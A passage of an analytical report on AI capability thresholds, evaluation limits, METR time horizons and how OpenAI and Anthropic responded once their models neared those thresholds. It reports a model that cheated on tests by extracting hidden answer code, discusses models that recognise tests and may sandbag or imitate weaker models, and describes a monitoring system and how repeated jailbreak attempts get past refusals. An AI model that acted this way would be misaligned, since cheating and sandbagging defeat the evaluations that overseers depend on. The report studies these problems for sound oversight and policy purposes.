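Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating indicators as tripwires that automatically trigger a response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when a model reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They note that models have already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. They would use indicators to structure regular reassessment, without committing to a particular response.

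The history they cite is weak evidence against if-then commitments, though. No government had promised to act when a model passed a bar exam, so governments' inaction mainly shows what happens when no promise is attached to a milestone. The harder problem for RAND's approach is that the people doing the reassessment may have reasons to keep going, such as a rival close behind or a product ready to sell, and a promise they can revise at that moment does little to bind them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that all 12 of the company policies it compared include a procedure for updates, but only 8 include plans for halting development.

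In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that "significantly help" well-supported teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues recount that Anthropic acknowledged that its Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave "significant help" on a literal reading, but argued that this reading missed the risk it had in mind. By July the threshold was stricter in one way, because a model had to replace scarce experts, and looser in another, because the damage had only to be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new wording probably describes the danger better, which fits RAND's warning about specifying thresholds in advance. But the company that the threshold was supposed to constrain rewrote it when its models arguably met the old wording.

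Companies will inevitably revise their commitments because the field is so young, so the useful safeguards are rules about who may revise a commitment and when. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company promises to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. Karnofsky suggested writing an escape clause into early voluntary commitments, allowing a company to stop complying if a less careful rival is close to building more capable models. This weakens the commitment but lets outsiders see in advance what would end it. A regulator could also require notice before a company loosens a threshold, or bar changes while a model is being assessed.

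## Can anyone tell when a capability threshold has been crossed?

Even clear thresholds that a company never loosens have no effect unless somebody notices that a model has reached one. Noticing this depends on evaluations, which are much better at showing what a model can do than what it can't.

### What a test result proves

When a model breaks into a test network, the testers know that it can break into networks of that kind. When it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, supplied the wrong software tools or stopped too soon, which evaluators call under-elicitation. They guard against this by, for instance, allowing many attempts or training the model further on similar problems, but they can't prove that a better attempt would also have failed. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) quotes Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote in 2024 that evaluations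 "can establish lower bounds on AI capabilities" but not upper ones.

To carry on without extra safeguards, a company has to show that its model lacks the capability, which is harder than showing that the model has it. If the model repeatedly fails tests for the capability, that makes its absence more likely but doesn't prove it. A company can instead take precautions when it cannot rule the capability out, as OpenAI did for Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

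The "cannot rule out" rule is cautious, but it depends on how much the testers know as well as on what the model can do, whereas Karnofsky's tripwire depends only on what the model can do. Two companies with identical models could reach different verdicts because one has better tests. If the models are in fact harmless, the company with cruder tests will add safeguards sooner, and it could delay them by improving its tests without changing the model. Predicting when such a trigger will fire therefore requires forecasting progress in testing as well as progress in AI.

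### Running out of hard tasks

METR's time horizon shows how a test can become too easy to measure a model's ability. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't, to set lower and upper bounds on the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR without a firm upper bound. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

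METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more (95% interval 8.5 to 55). Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the test set take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that set.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Transformer's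 *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the first figure would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, while the last is nearly seven working weeks.

METR called none of these figures robust. It still judged, from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Without robust measurements, METR relied partly on a forecast of how capable a model of that date should be. This was a sensible way to judge Sol, but it would work worst for a model that broke sharply from the trend, which is when a threshold matters most.

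METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Their November update included work that takes judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research needs judgement as well as coding, so whether a model seems close to a threshold for automated research depends on which tasks the testers choose.

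Human completion times are also less certain for longer tasks. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and had to estimate the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 16 hours might then really be at 7 hours or 37. The chart is therefore more reliable for studying trends than for telling whether a model has crossed a threshold, which depends on the horizon itself.

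Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is larger still. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. METR had expected some gap, because an expert may need only a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer would take. Naam's OpenAI figure also includes his own adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. Even so, a threshold of "a ten-hour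 horizon" would mean very different things on the two scales.

Tests of specific dangers have the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The Institute stressed that this showed the model's minimum capabilities, since a perfect score can't show whether the model could have broken into a harder network.

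### Tests that a model recognises

Some models can apparently tell when they are being tested. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of this awareness than its predecessor showed. A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual, or do worse on purpose.

Researchers have trained models to imitate the results of a weaker model. This shows that concealment is possible, but it isn't evidence that models do it unprompted. It does make a model's failure on a test harder to interpret, because further attempts to draw out the ability might only produce more imitation. METR adds that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer visible faults than Sol, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

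*What Lies Beyond Perception* studies the evaluator. An evaluator that can't tell two situations apart can't certify any difference between them, so no amount of testing will expose a perfect imitation of a weaker model. A sharper evaluator can expose an imperfect imitation, but for the most advanced systems there may be no evaluator sharp enough.

High scores can also mislead, because test questions can end up in a model's training data and the model may then reproduce memorized answers. Keeping the questions secret avoids this, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them.

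### From test scores to real help

Researchers have now run a trial much like the one Karnofsky suggested for biological weapons, in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet plus the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and gave the other 76 only the internet.

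For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through harmless tasks resembling the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a full laboratory but no instructions. Staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure, which the researchers chose beforehand, was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

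Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with models did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They got further than the other group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

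That interval includes both no help and more than a doubling, so the trial could not rule out that mid-2025 models had crossed a threshold set at a doubling. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but the trial produced far fewer successes than expected. They calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance would take more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had.

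The trial is still good evidence that a high score on a biology exam doesn't prove a model gives practical help. Language models already outperformed experts on such exams, yet both groups in the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Novices may not know what to ask, or may not notice wrong answers, such as the incorrect DNA sequences and materials the models often suggested.

The result from Hong and colleagues is weaker evidence about the danger today. Participants worked on separate steps instead of a whole project, had four-hour sessions and received only four hours of training in using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. It also depends on the comparison, since the same model would look less helpful beside last year's models than beside a search engine.

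A trial like this is also slow. OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models while the participants were still in the laboratory, and the results came out six months after the last session. A company that ran such a trial on each model would learn more than it does from exams, but mostly about models it had already replaced.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Since no test is perfect, a company has to decide how much evidence should trigger its safeguards. Suppose it gives a new model ten tasks. A model with the dangerous capability passes each task 70% of the time, and a model without it passes each 30% of the time, perhaps because some tasks have easy solutions that their designers missed. Task results are independent. A false alarm causes 100 units of harm through delay and needless safeguards, and a missed alarm causes 1,000.

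The table gives the average cost of four alarm levels, depending on how likely it was, before testing, that the model had the capability.

| Alarm if the model passes at least | False alarm rate | Missed alarm rate | Average cost, 1% likely | Average cost, 10% likely | Average cost, 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 35% | 1% | 35 | 33 | 23 |
| 5 of 10 | 15% | 5% | 15 | 18 | 31 |
| 6 of 10 | 5% | 15% | 6 | 19 | 78 |
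| 7 of 10 | 1% | 35% | 5 | 36 | 176 |

The best number of passes at which to raise the alarm is seven if the capability is 1% likely before testing, five if it is 10% likely and four if it is 50% likely. Given the assumed losses from a false alarm and a missed capability, the alarm is worth raising whenever the chance after testing that the model has the capability exceeds 1 in 11. Each pass multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each failure multiplies them by 3/7, so a company that already thinks the capability likely should raise the alarm after fewer passes.

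People who weigh missed and false alarms differently will also choose different levels. If a missed alarm were weighted at 10,000 units, the best levels would fall to five, four and three. False alarms may also do harm beyond the delay they cause. Mengesha warns that they erode a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

This requires estimating the probability that the model being tested already has the capability, but not guessing the year the capability will arrive. The probability depends on how far the model is likely to have advanced beyond the last one. A company that expects slow progress will start near 1%, and one that expects a sudden jump will start higher, so the two can respond differently to the same six passes.

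Real testers are worse off than this imaginary company. They can estimate how often harmless models pass by testing older ones, but they have few or no models known to be dangerous, so the missed alarm rate is mostly a guess. The tasks also aren't independent, because a model may fail all ten for the same reason, such as a poor testing method or the model recognising the test.

### Making the alarm more reliable

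One response is to bring in independent evaluators, who have less reason to hope for a reassuring answer. The best evidence for this approach is METR's investigation at Anthropic. In August 2026, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company judged that its models had not reached its threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's October estimate was close to that doubling, but its overall range was 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing her colleagues' report, said the threshold looked already crossed.

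Zvi adds that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the underlying pace had not changed. The acceleration became clear only with the unreleased models. Outsiders therefore needed inside access to see the case for acceleration, although so wide a range does not settle whether it happened.

Most outside testing is much more limited. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 through an online interface before its release, and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. When METR tested Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports no such interference, but warns the public not to rely on its evaluation as formal oversight.

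Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but that companies still decide who gets in. It contrasts this arrangement with bank examiners, who are more strictly independent. Another obstacle, according to Anterola and colleagues, is that companies often rely on private tests, so a third party can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold. They want a shared measurement procedure that auditors could use now and a regulator could enforce later.

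Using several indicators helps if they can fail for different reasons. With twenty independent tasks and an alarm at ten passes, the false alarm rate in the example falls from 15% to about 5% and the missed alarm rate from 5% to about 2%. Ten more tasks of the same kind would add little if the model recognised them all. A better mix for biology might be exams, trials with novices and reports from experts who use the model in their work. Somebody then has to decide what to do when the indicators disagree, as the exams and the wet-lab trial did.

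A company can also set its threshold below the danger point, as in Karnofsky's buffer. In the example, triggering the alarm at four passes instead of five reduces missed alarms from about 5% to 1% but raises false alarms from 15% to 35%. The right size for the buffer depends on how fast models improve and how long the safeguards take to build.

The last response is to put the burden of proof on the developer, so that missing evidence counts against it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a scoring system in which regulators give each model an estimate and a confidence interval, and score a laboratory more conservatively the less it reveals. In its hypothetical example, a model has an autonomy score of 0.70, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.85. A regulator that used the pessimistic end would treat the score as 0.85 until the laboratory supplied enough evidence to narrow the range.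 For the ten tasks, this is like starting from a high probability and making the developer bring it down.

No one can prove that a model lacks a capability, so a rule that required developers to prove it would treat every advanced model as having crossed the threshold. A workable rule would require a stated amount of effort, such as a set number of expert hours spent trying to draw the capability out of a model without its safeguards, with outsiders checking the work. Regulators would have to raise that amount as models improved, and they would struggle to judge how much was enough without their own testers.

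## Does a capability trigger leave enough time to respond?

Even a reliable test is little help if a model reaches the trigger six months before it becomes dangerous and the safeguards take a year to build. Some of that time goes before anybody in a position to act knows that the model has reached the trigger (the detection delay). More goes while people agree what to do (the decision delay). After that comes the lead time, which is how long it takes to put the response in place. A trigger therefore works only if

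time from trigger to danger ≥ detection delay + decision delay + lead time.

This condition contains no date, so a trigger that met it in 2027 would also meet it in 2047 if models were improving at the same speed. But the left-hand side depends on that speed, so anyone who sets a trigger has to estimate the rate of progress, even if they have no opinion about when transformative AI will arrive.

### Where the trigger has to sit

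Suppose, purely for illustration, that models become dangerous at a METR time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks, and that the whole response takes 12 months. If horizons double every d months, models take d × log₂(160/H) months to get from a trigger at H hours to the danger point. For this to equal 12 months, H must be 160 / 2^(12/d). The trigger must therefore be set at about 49 hours if the doubling time is seven months, 20 hours if it is four months, and about 9 hours if it is 89 days.

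All three rates come from METR's data. The seven-month figure, published in March 2025, covers the whole period since 2019, and METR got the same result, 196 days, after revising its tasks in January 2026. The 89-day figure also comes from the January revision but covers only models released since 2024. It is sensitive to the choice of tasks, since METR's older set gave 109 days for the same period, and it predates a correction METR made to its measurements in March 2026.

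The most recent figure for the doubling time of AI task length is four months, from Newsroom America's November 2026 account of METR's latest update. The article attributed this figure to the original chart, which had shown seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days (interval 107 to 161) that METR measured in January for models released since 2023.

An error in the rate shortens or lengthens the warning time proportionally. The table shows how many months each trigger would leave before models reached 160 hours.

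| Trigger | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 hours | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 20 hours | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| 9 hours | 29 | 17 | 12 |

A planner who relied on the trend since 2019 and set the trigger at 49 hours would get seven months of warning at the current pace, and the response would be five months late. A 9-hour trigger gives enough time at all three rates, but if horizons went back to doubling every seven months, the safeguards would be ready 17 months early.

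Errors in measuring the horizon have a similar effect. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at METR's tasks raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. If the danger point stays where it is, that removes between one and a half and just over two months of warning at a four-month doubling time. Testers also can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with METR's January tasks, so they could use them to check the 9-hour trigger but not the other two.

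Models also improve in steps. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 15 hours and its successor has one of 60. The 20-hour trigger fires as soon as somebody tests the successor, but at a four-month doubling time, that leaves less than six months instead of 12. If the successor's horizon were 160 hours, the trigger would give no warning.

New methods can change the trend. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A planner who had extrapolated from earlier models would have expected slower progress.

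In this example, the 12-month response may already be too late. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. At a four-month doubling time, 160 hours would be eight to ten months away. Naam disputes such estimates because AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks, and if the danger depends on real work, there is more time to respond. The 160-hour figure is also invented for this example, since nobody has shown at what horizon, if any, a model becomes dangerous.

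### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A trigger based on past rates will fire too late if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Going from 20 hours to 160 then takes 4 + 3 + 2.25 months, a little over nine months instead of 12.

The best evidence that this is happening is METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. If that figure is accurate, most of the extra output did not turn into better models, because the pace of progress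 only about doubled. But the figure came partly from informal polls, so staff may have overestimated their gains.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead estimated the gain from the amount of code merged. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that AI coding tools more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He notes that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The assumption about quality is also doubtful, since AI can produce a lot of unnecessary code.

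There is also evidence against a sustained doubling. Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), says that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR thought this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

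METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions. But in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

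The evidence that one company sped up for about a year is fairly strong, but the evidence that the whole industry has doubled its pace is weak. Even the lower estimates of the speed-up would reduce the time a trigger leaves. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a model's 80% horizon doubles with roughly every five-point rise on the index behind Anthropic's scores, so horizons should double sooner if scores rise faster. The 20-hour trigger would then leave about 11 months at a speed-up of 1.1, under nine at 1.4 and just over six at 1.9. These figures may count some of the acceleration twice, because the four-month doubling time already includes some recent models.

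Nobody knows whether the speed-up will continue. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but changed its mind several times as more information came in. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which raises total research effort, which produces better models. He thinks the assessment rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will block the loop, since progress has already doubled without being blocked. But a shortage could still slow progress later. He moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate its own research soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating after that.

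Experts have not been good at forecasting this rate. Zvi points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A trigger based on a forecast of the rate may therefore be no easier to get right than one based on a forecast of the date, but people can measure the rate as they go and move the trigger.

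The time left to respond also depends on how much of AI research must be automated before the trigger fires. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. If that happened, a trigger set at full automation would fire after progress had already sped up, when the least warning remained.

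### How long it takes to notice and decide

METR can measure a model's time horizon fairly quickly, in as little as one to two weeks, but it may publish much later and skips some models altogether. Annual assessments would be far too infrequent, because at the current pace time horizons would grow eightfold between them. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators continuously, more as a trading firm would than as governments usually monitor technology.

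Arguments about what the results mean take longer, as with Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public August report said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had passed 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

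METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed this early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. If the threshold had been the 20-hour trigger, that delay would have used up about one of its three doublings. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, so the delay probably did no harm. But Rodriguez reports that, by the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have strong protection against theft and close monitoring of its AI development, so any delay in noticing leaves less time to build them.

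The decision was also still unsettled in November, when McCandlish said that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

### How long the responses take

Twelve months is optimistic for many of the responses people want to tie to triggers. Security against theft is the clearest case. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes the levels of security that many company policies borrow from RAND. The middle level should keep out hacking groups that no state backs, and the higher ones should keep out states. Painter, METR's policy director, said people still debated whether a company could keep a state out at all, or for how long. The lead time for keeping states out is therefore unknown, so we can't be sure that any trigger would leave enough time.

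Small companies would find it harder still. Painter said a company with fewer than 30 people could reach the frontier, but someone had told him that meeting the security requirements might mean moving the whole team onto security.

Hardware controls can begin quickly but take effect slowly, since even a ban on chip exports takes a year or two to weaken a rival's models. A rule that future chips must carry a monitoring device would be even slower, because it would not apply to the chips already in data centres.

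The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began a year after that. At a four-month doubling time, 39 months is almost ten doublings, so a legislature that waited for a trigger before drafting such a law would have to set the trigger at a time horizon of about 11 minutes for the law to be in force by 160 hours. In METR's January data, that trigger would have fired between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024, with a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, with a horizon of about one hour.

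Evaluation institutes are faster to set up. In April 2023, Britain announced the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and the institute published its first model test results in May 2024. But a new institute lacks experience, and its hardest tests can take months to build.

Support for people who lose their jobs takes the longest to set up, because higher unemployment insurance, more retraining places and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all need years of preparation. Sarma and colleagues therefore write that the means of responding "must be built in advance". They add that waiting for job losses before acting assumes the disruption will unfold over years. If AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, workers might have no comparable new jobs to retrain for.

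When responses take this long, a trigger can only activate something that already exists. A legislature can pass a law today whose duties begin at a capability threshold, so that only the regulator's decision and the company's compliance have to happen within the warning period. Some laws already use training compute thresholds in a similar way.

### Safety buffers

The usual way to allow for lead time is a safety buffer below the danger point. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, measured progress towards danger in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A technique that improves results as much as doubling the computing power counts as a doubling. Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after training.

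A buffer has to be wider than the gap between tests, since a model that falls just short of the warning level at one test could have nearly four times the effective compute by the next. How long a buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. A fourfold gap lasts about seven months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and under six months if it grows twentyfold. Google DeepMind's movable alert thresholds allow for changes in this rate, provided that the company notices them in time and is willing to move a threshold when doing so costs it money.

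People are likely to accept the false alarms that come with a wide buffer if the response is a small burden, like extra monitoring. State-level security needs the widest buffer, but it is so burdensome that people will resist false alarms.

A company that halts development until its safeguards are ready doesn't need a buffer, unless its rivals are close to the danger point. But Painter thought it very likely that developers would feel pressure to break their own limits because another developer had. He attributed part of that pressure to safeguards not being ready when companies needed them. So the longer safeguards take to build, the harder it also is to keep the promise to stop.

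### Can preparation wait for a trigger too?

If a safeguard takes too long to build after the trigger, planners can add an earlier trigger for the preparation. Flood planners do this when they set a date for choosing a barrier decades before they need it. But the earlier trigger has its own detection and decision delays, and the preparation may depend on earlier work. State-level security, for example, needs specialists, who must be trained first. Each earlier trigger has to be set at a lower level of capability.

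The regress stops at a trigger set below what models can already do, because that trigger has already fired and the work is due now. In the example, a model at 16 hours is 3.3 doublings from the danger point, or about 13 months at a four-month doubling time. Any sequence of preparations that takes longer than that has to start immediately. The limit is about 23 months if the doubling time is seven months, and under ten months if it is 89 days. Two planners who disagree about the rate will disagree only about tasks that take between ten and 23 months. New social insurance and major legislation have to start now at any of these rates.

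Even someone who expects transformative AI in 2050 can accept preparing before the trigger if the first step is cheap. Drafting a law or planning a benefits system costs little compared with implementing it. People with long timelines have good reason to object to state-level security, however, because much of its cost comes early. One compromise is to pay for research and designs now and start construction only when the trigger is met, which shortens the lead time without committing anyone to the full cost.

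If-then commitments may start some of this preparation without a separate trigger. Painter said that, in his experience, companies with such commitments hired more people for security and safety than they otherwise would have, because managers realised that missing safeguards could delay a future model. He gave no figures, and METR helped to devise the commitments. The incentive also depends on managers expecting to reach the threshold soon. A company that thinks the threshold is 20 years away has little reason to hire anyone now, and if it is wrong, it will have the least time to catch up.

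## What did companies do when their thresholds were reached?

Now that several thresholds have become relevant, it is easier to judge whether if-then commitments make companies prepare early. The first case was in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into numbered levels. ASL-2 covered every earlier model, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft.

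### Safeguards before certainty

Anthropic had promised to apply ASL-3 safeguards to any model that reached its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to any model it could not yet show to be well short of that threshold. It applied them to Opus 4 for the second reason. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed the stronger protections and might remove them if later tests showed it didn't. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4 under its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

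To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous weapons information. To prevent theft of Claude's weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights are very large files, so copying them out would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice.

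These safeguards were ready on release day because Anthropic had started early. In February 2025, about three months before the release, it judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 but warned that its next models might. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that Anthropic decided to build the protections while Sonnet 3.7 was still its newest model. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic also made the standard slightly easier to meet by revising its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

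OpenAI's first High ratings followed much the same pattern. Its Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model rated High. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, more testing, help from outside experts and tighter security. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help. In February 2026 it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, because of the risk of cyberattacks.

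In all three cases the company acted before it knew whether its model had crossed the threshold, as a cautious trigger should ensure. But this uncertainty can last a long time. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) could no longer argue strongly that its models' biological risk was low, because they passed most of the quick tests. Those results were not enough to show that the risk was high, and a laboratory trial Anthropic supported did not settle the question.

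### Astra, from doubt to release in four weeks

Cyber capabilities are easier to confirm, because testers can watch a model attack real software. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. It paused internal activities that did not meet its new security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

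OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. The system alerts staff to any likely breach of a critical security boundary, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

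On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

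OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. It gave a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work, restricted everyone else, and planned to extend that access to more defenders later. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

The company itself judged that these measures were enough. In its own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the user would still face classifiers and account checks. But refusals alone would not have stopped a determined attacker, which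 helps explain the limits on access.

Astra is the best evidence so far that a capability trigger can work. OpenAI took one day to announce its doubts, and less than four weeks later it had a release with new safeguards. It could move that fast partly because it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February. The High rating had, in effect, been the earlier trigger for preparation.

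But OpenAI worked out much of what its Critical threshold required only after the threshold was triggered. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework on 18 August, 11 days after the first warning about Astra. Accounts also conflict on who was applying the framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed.

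### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

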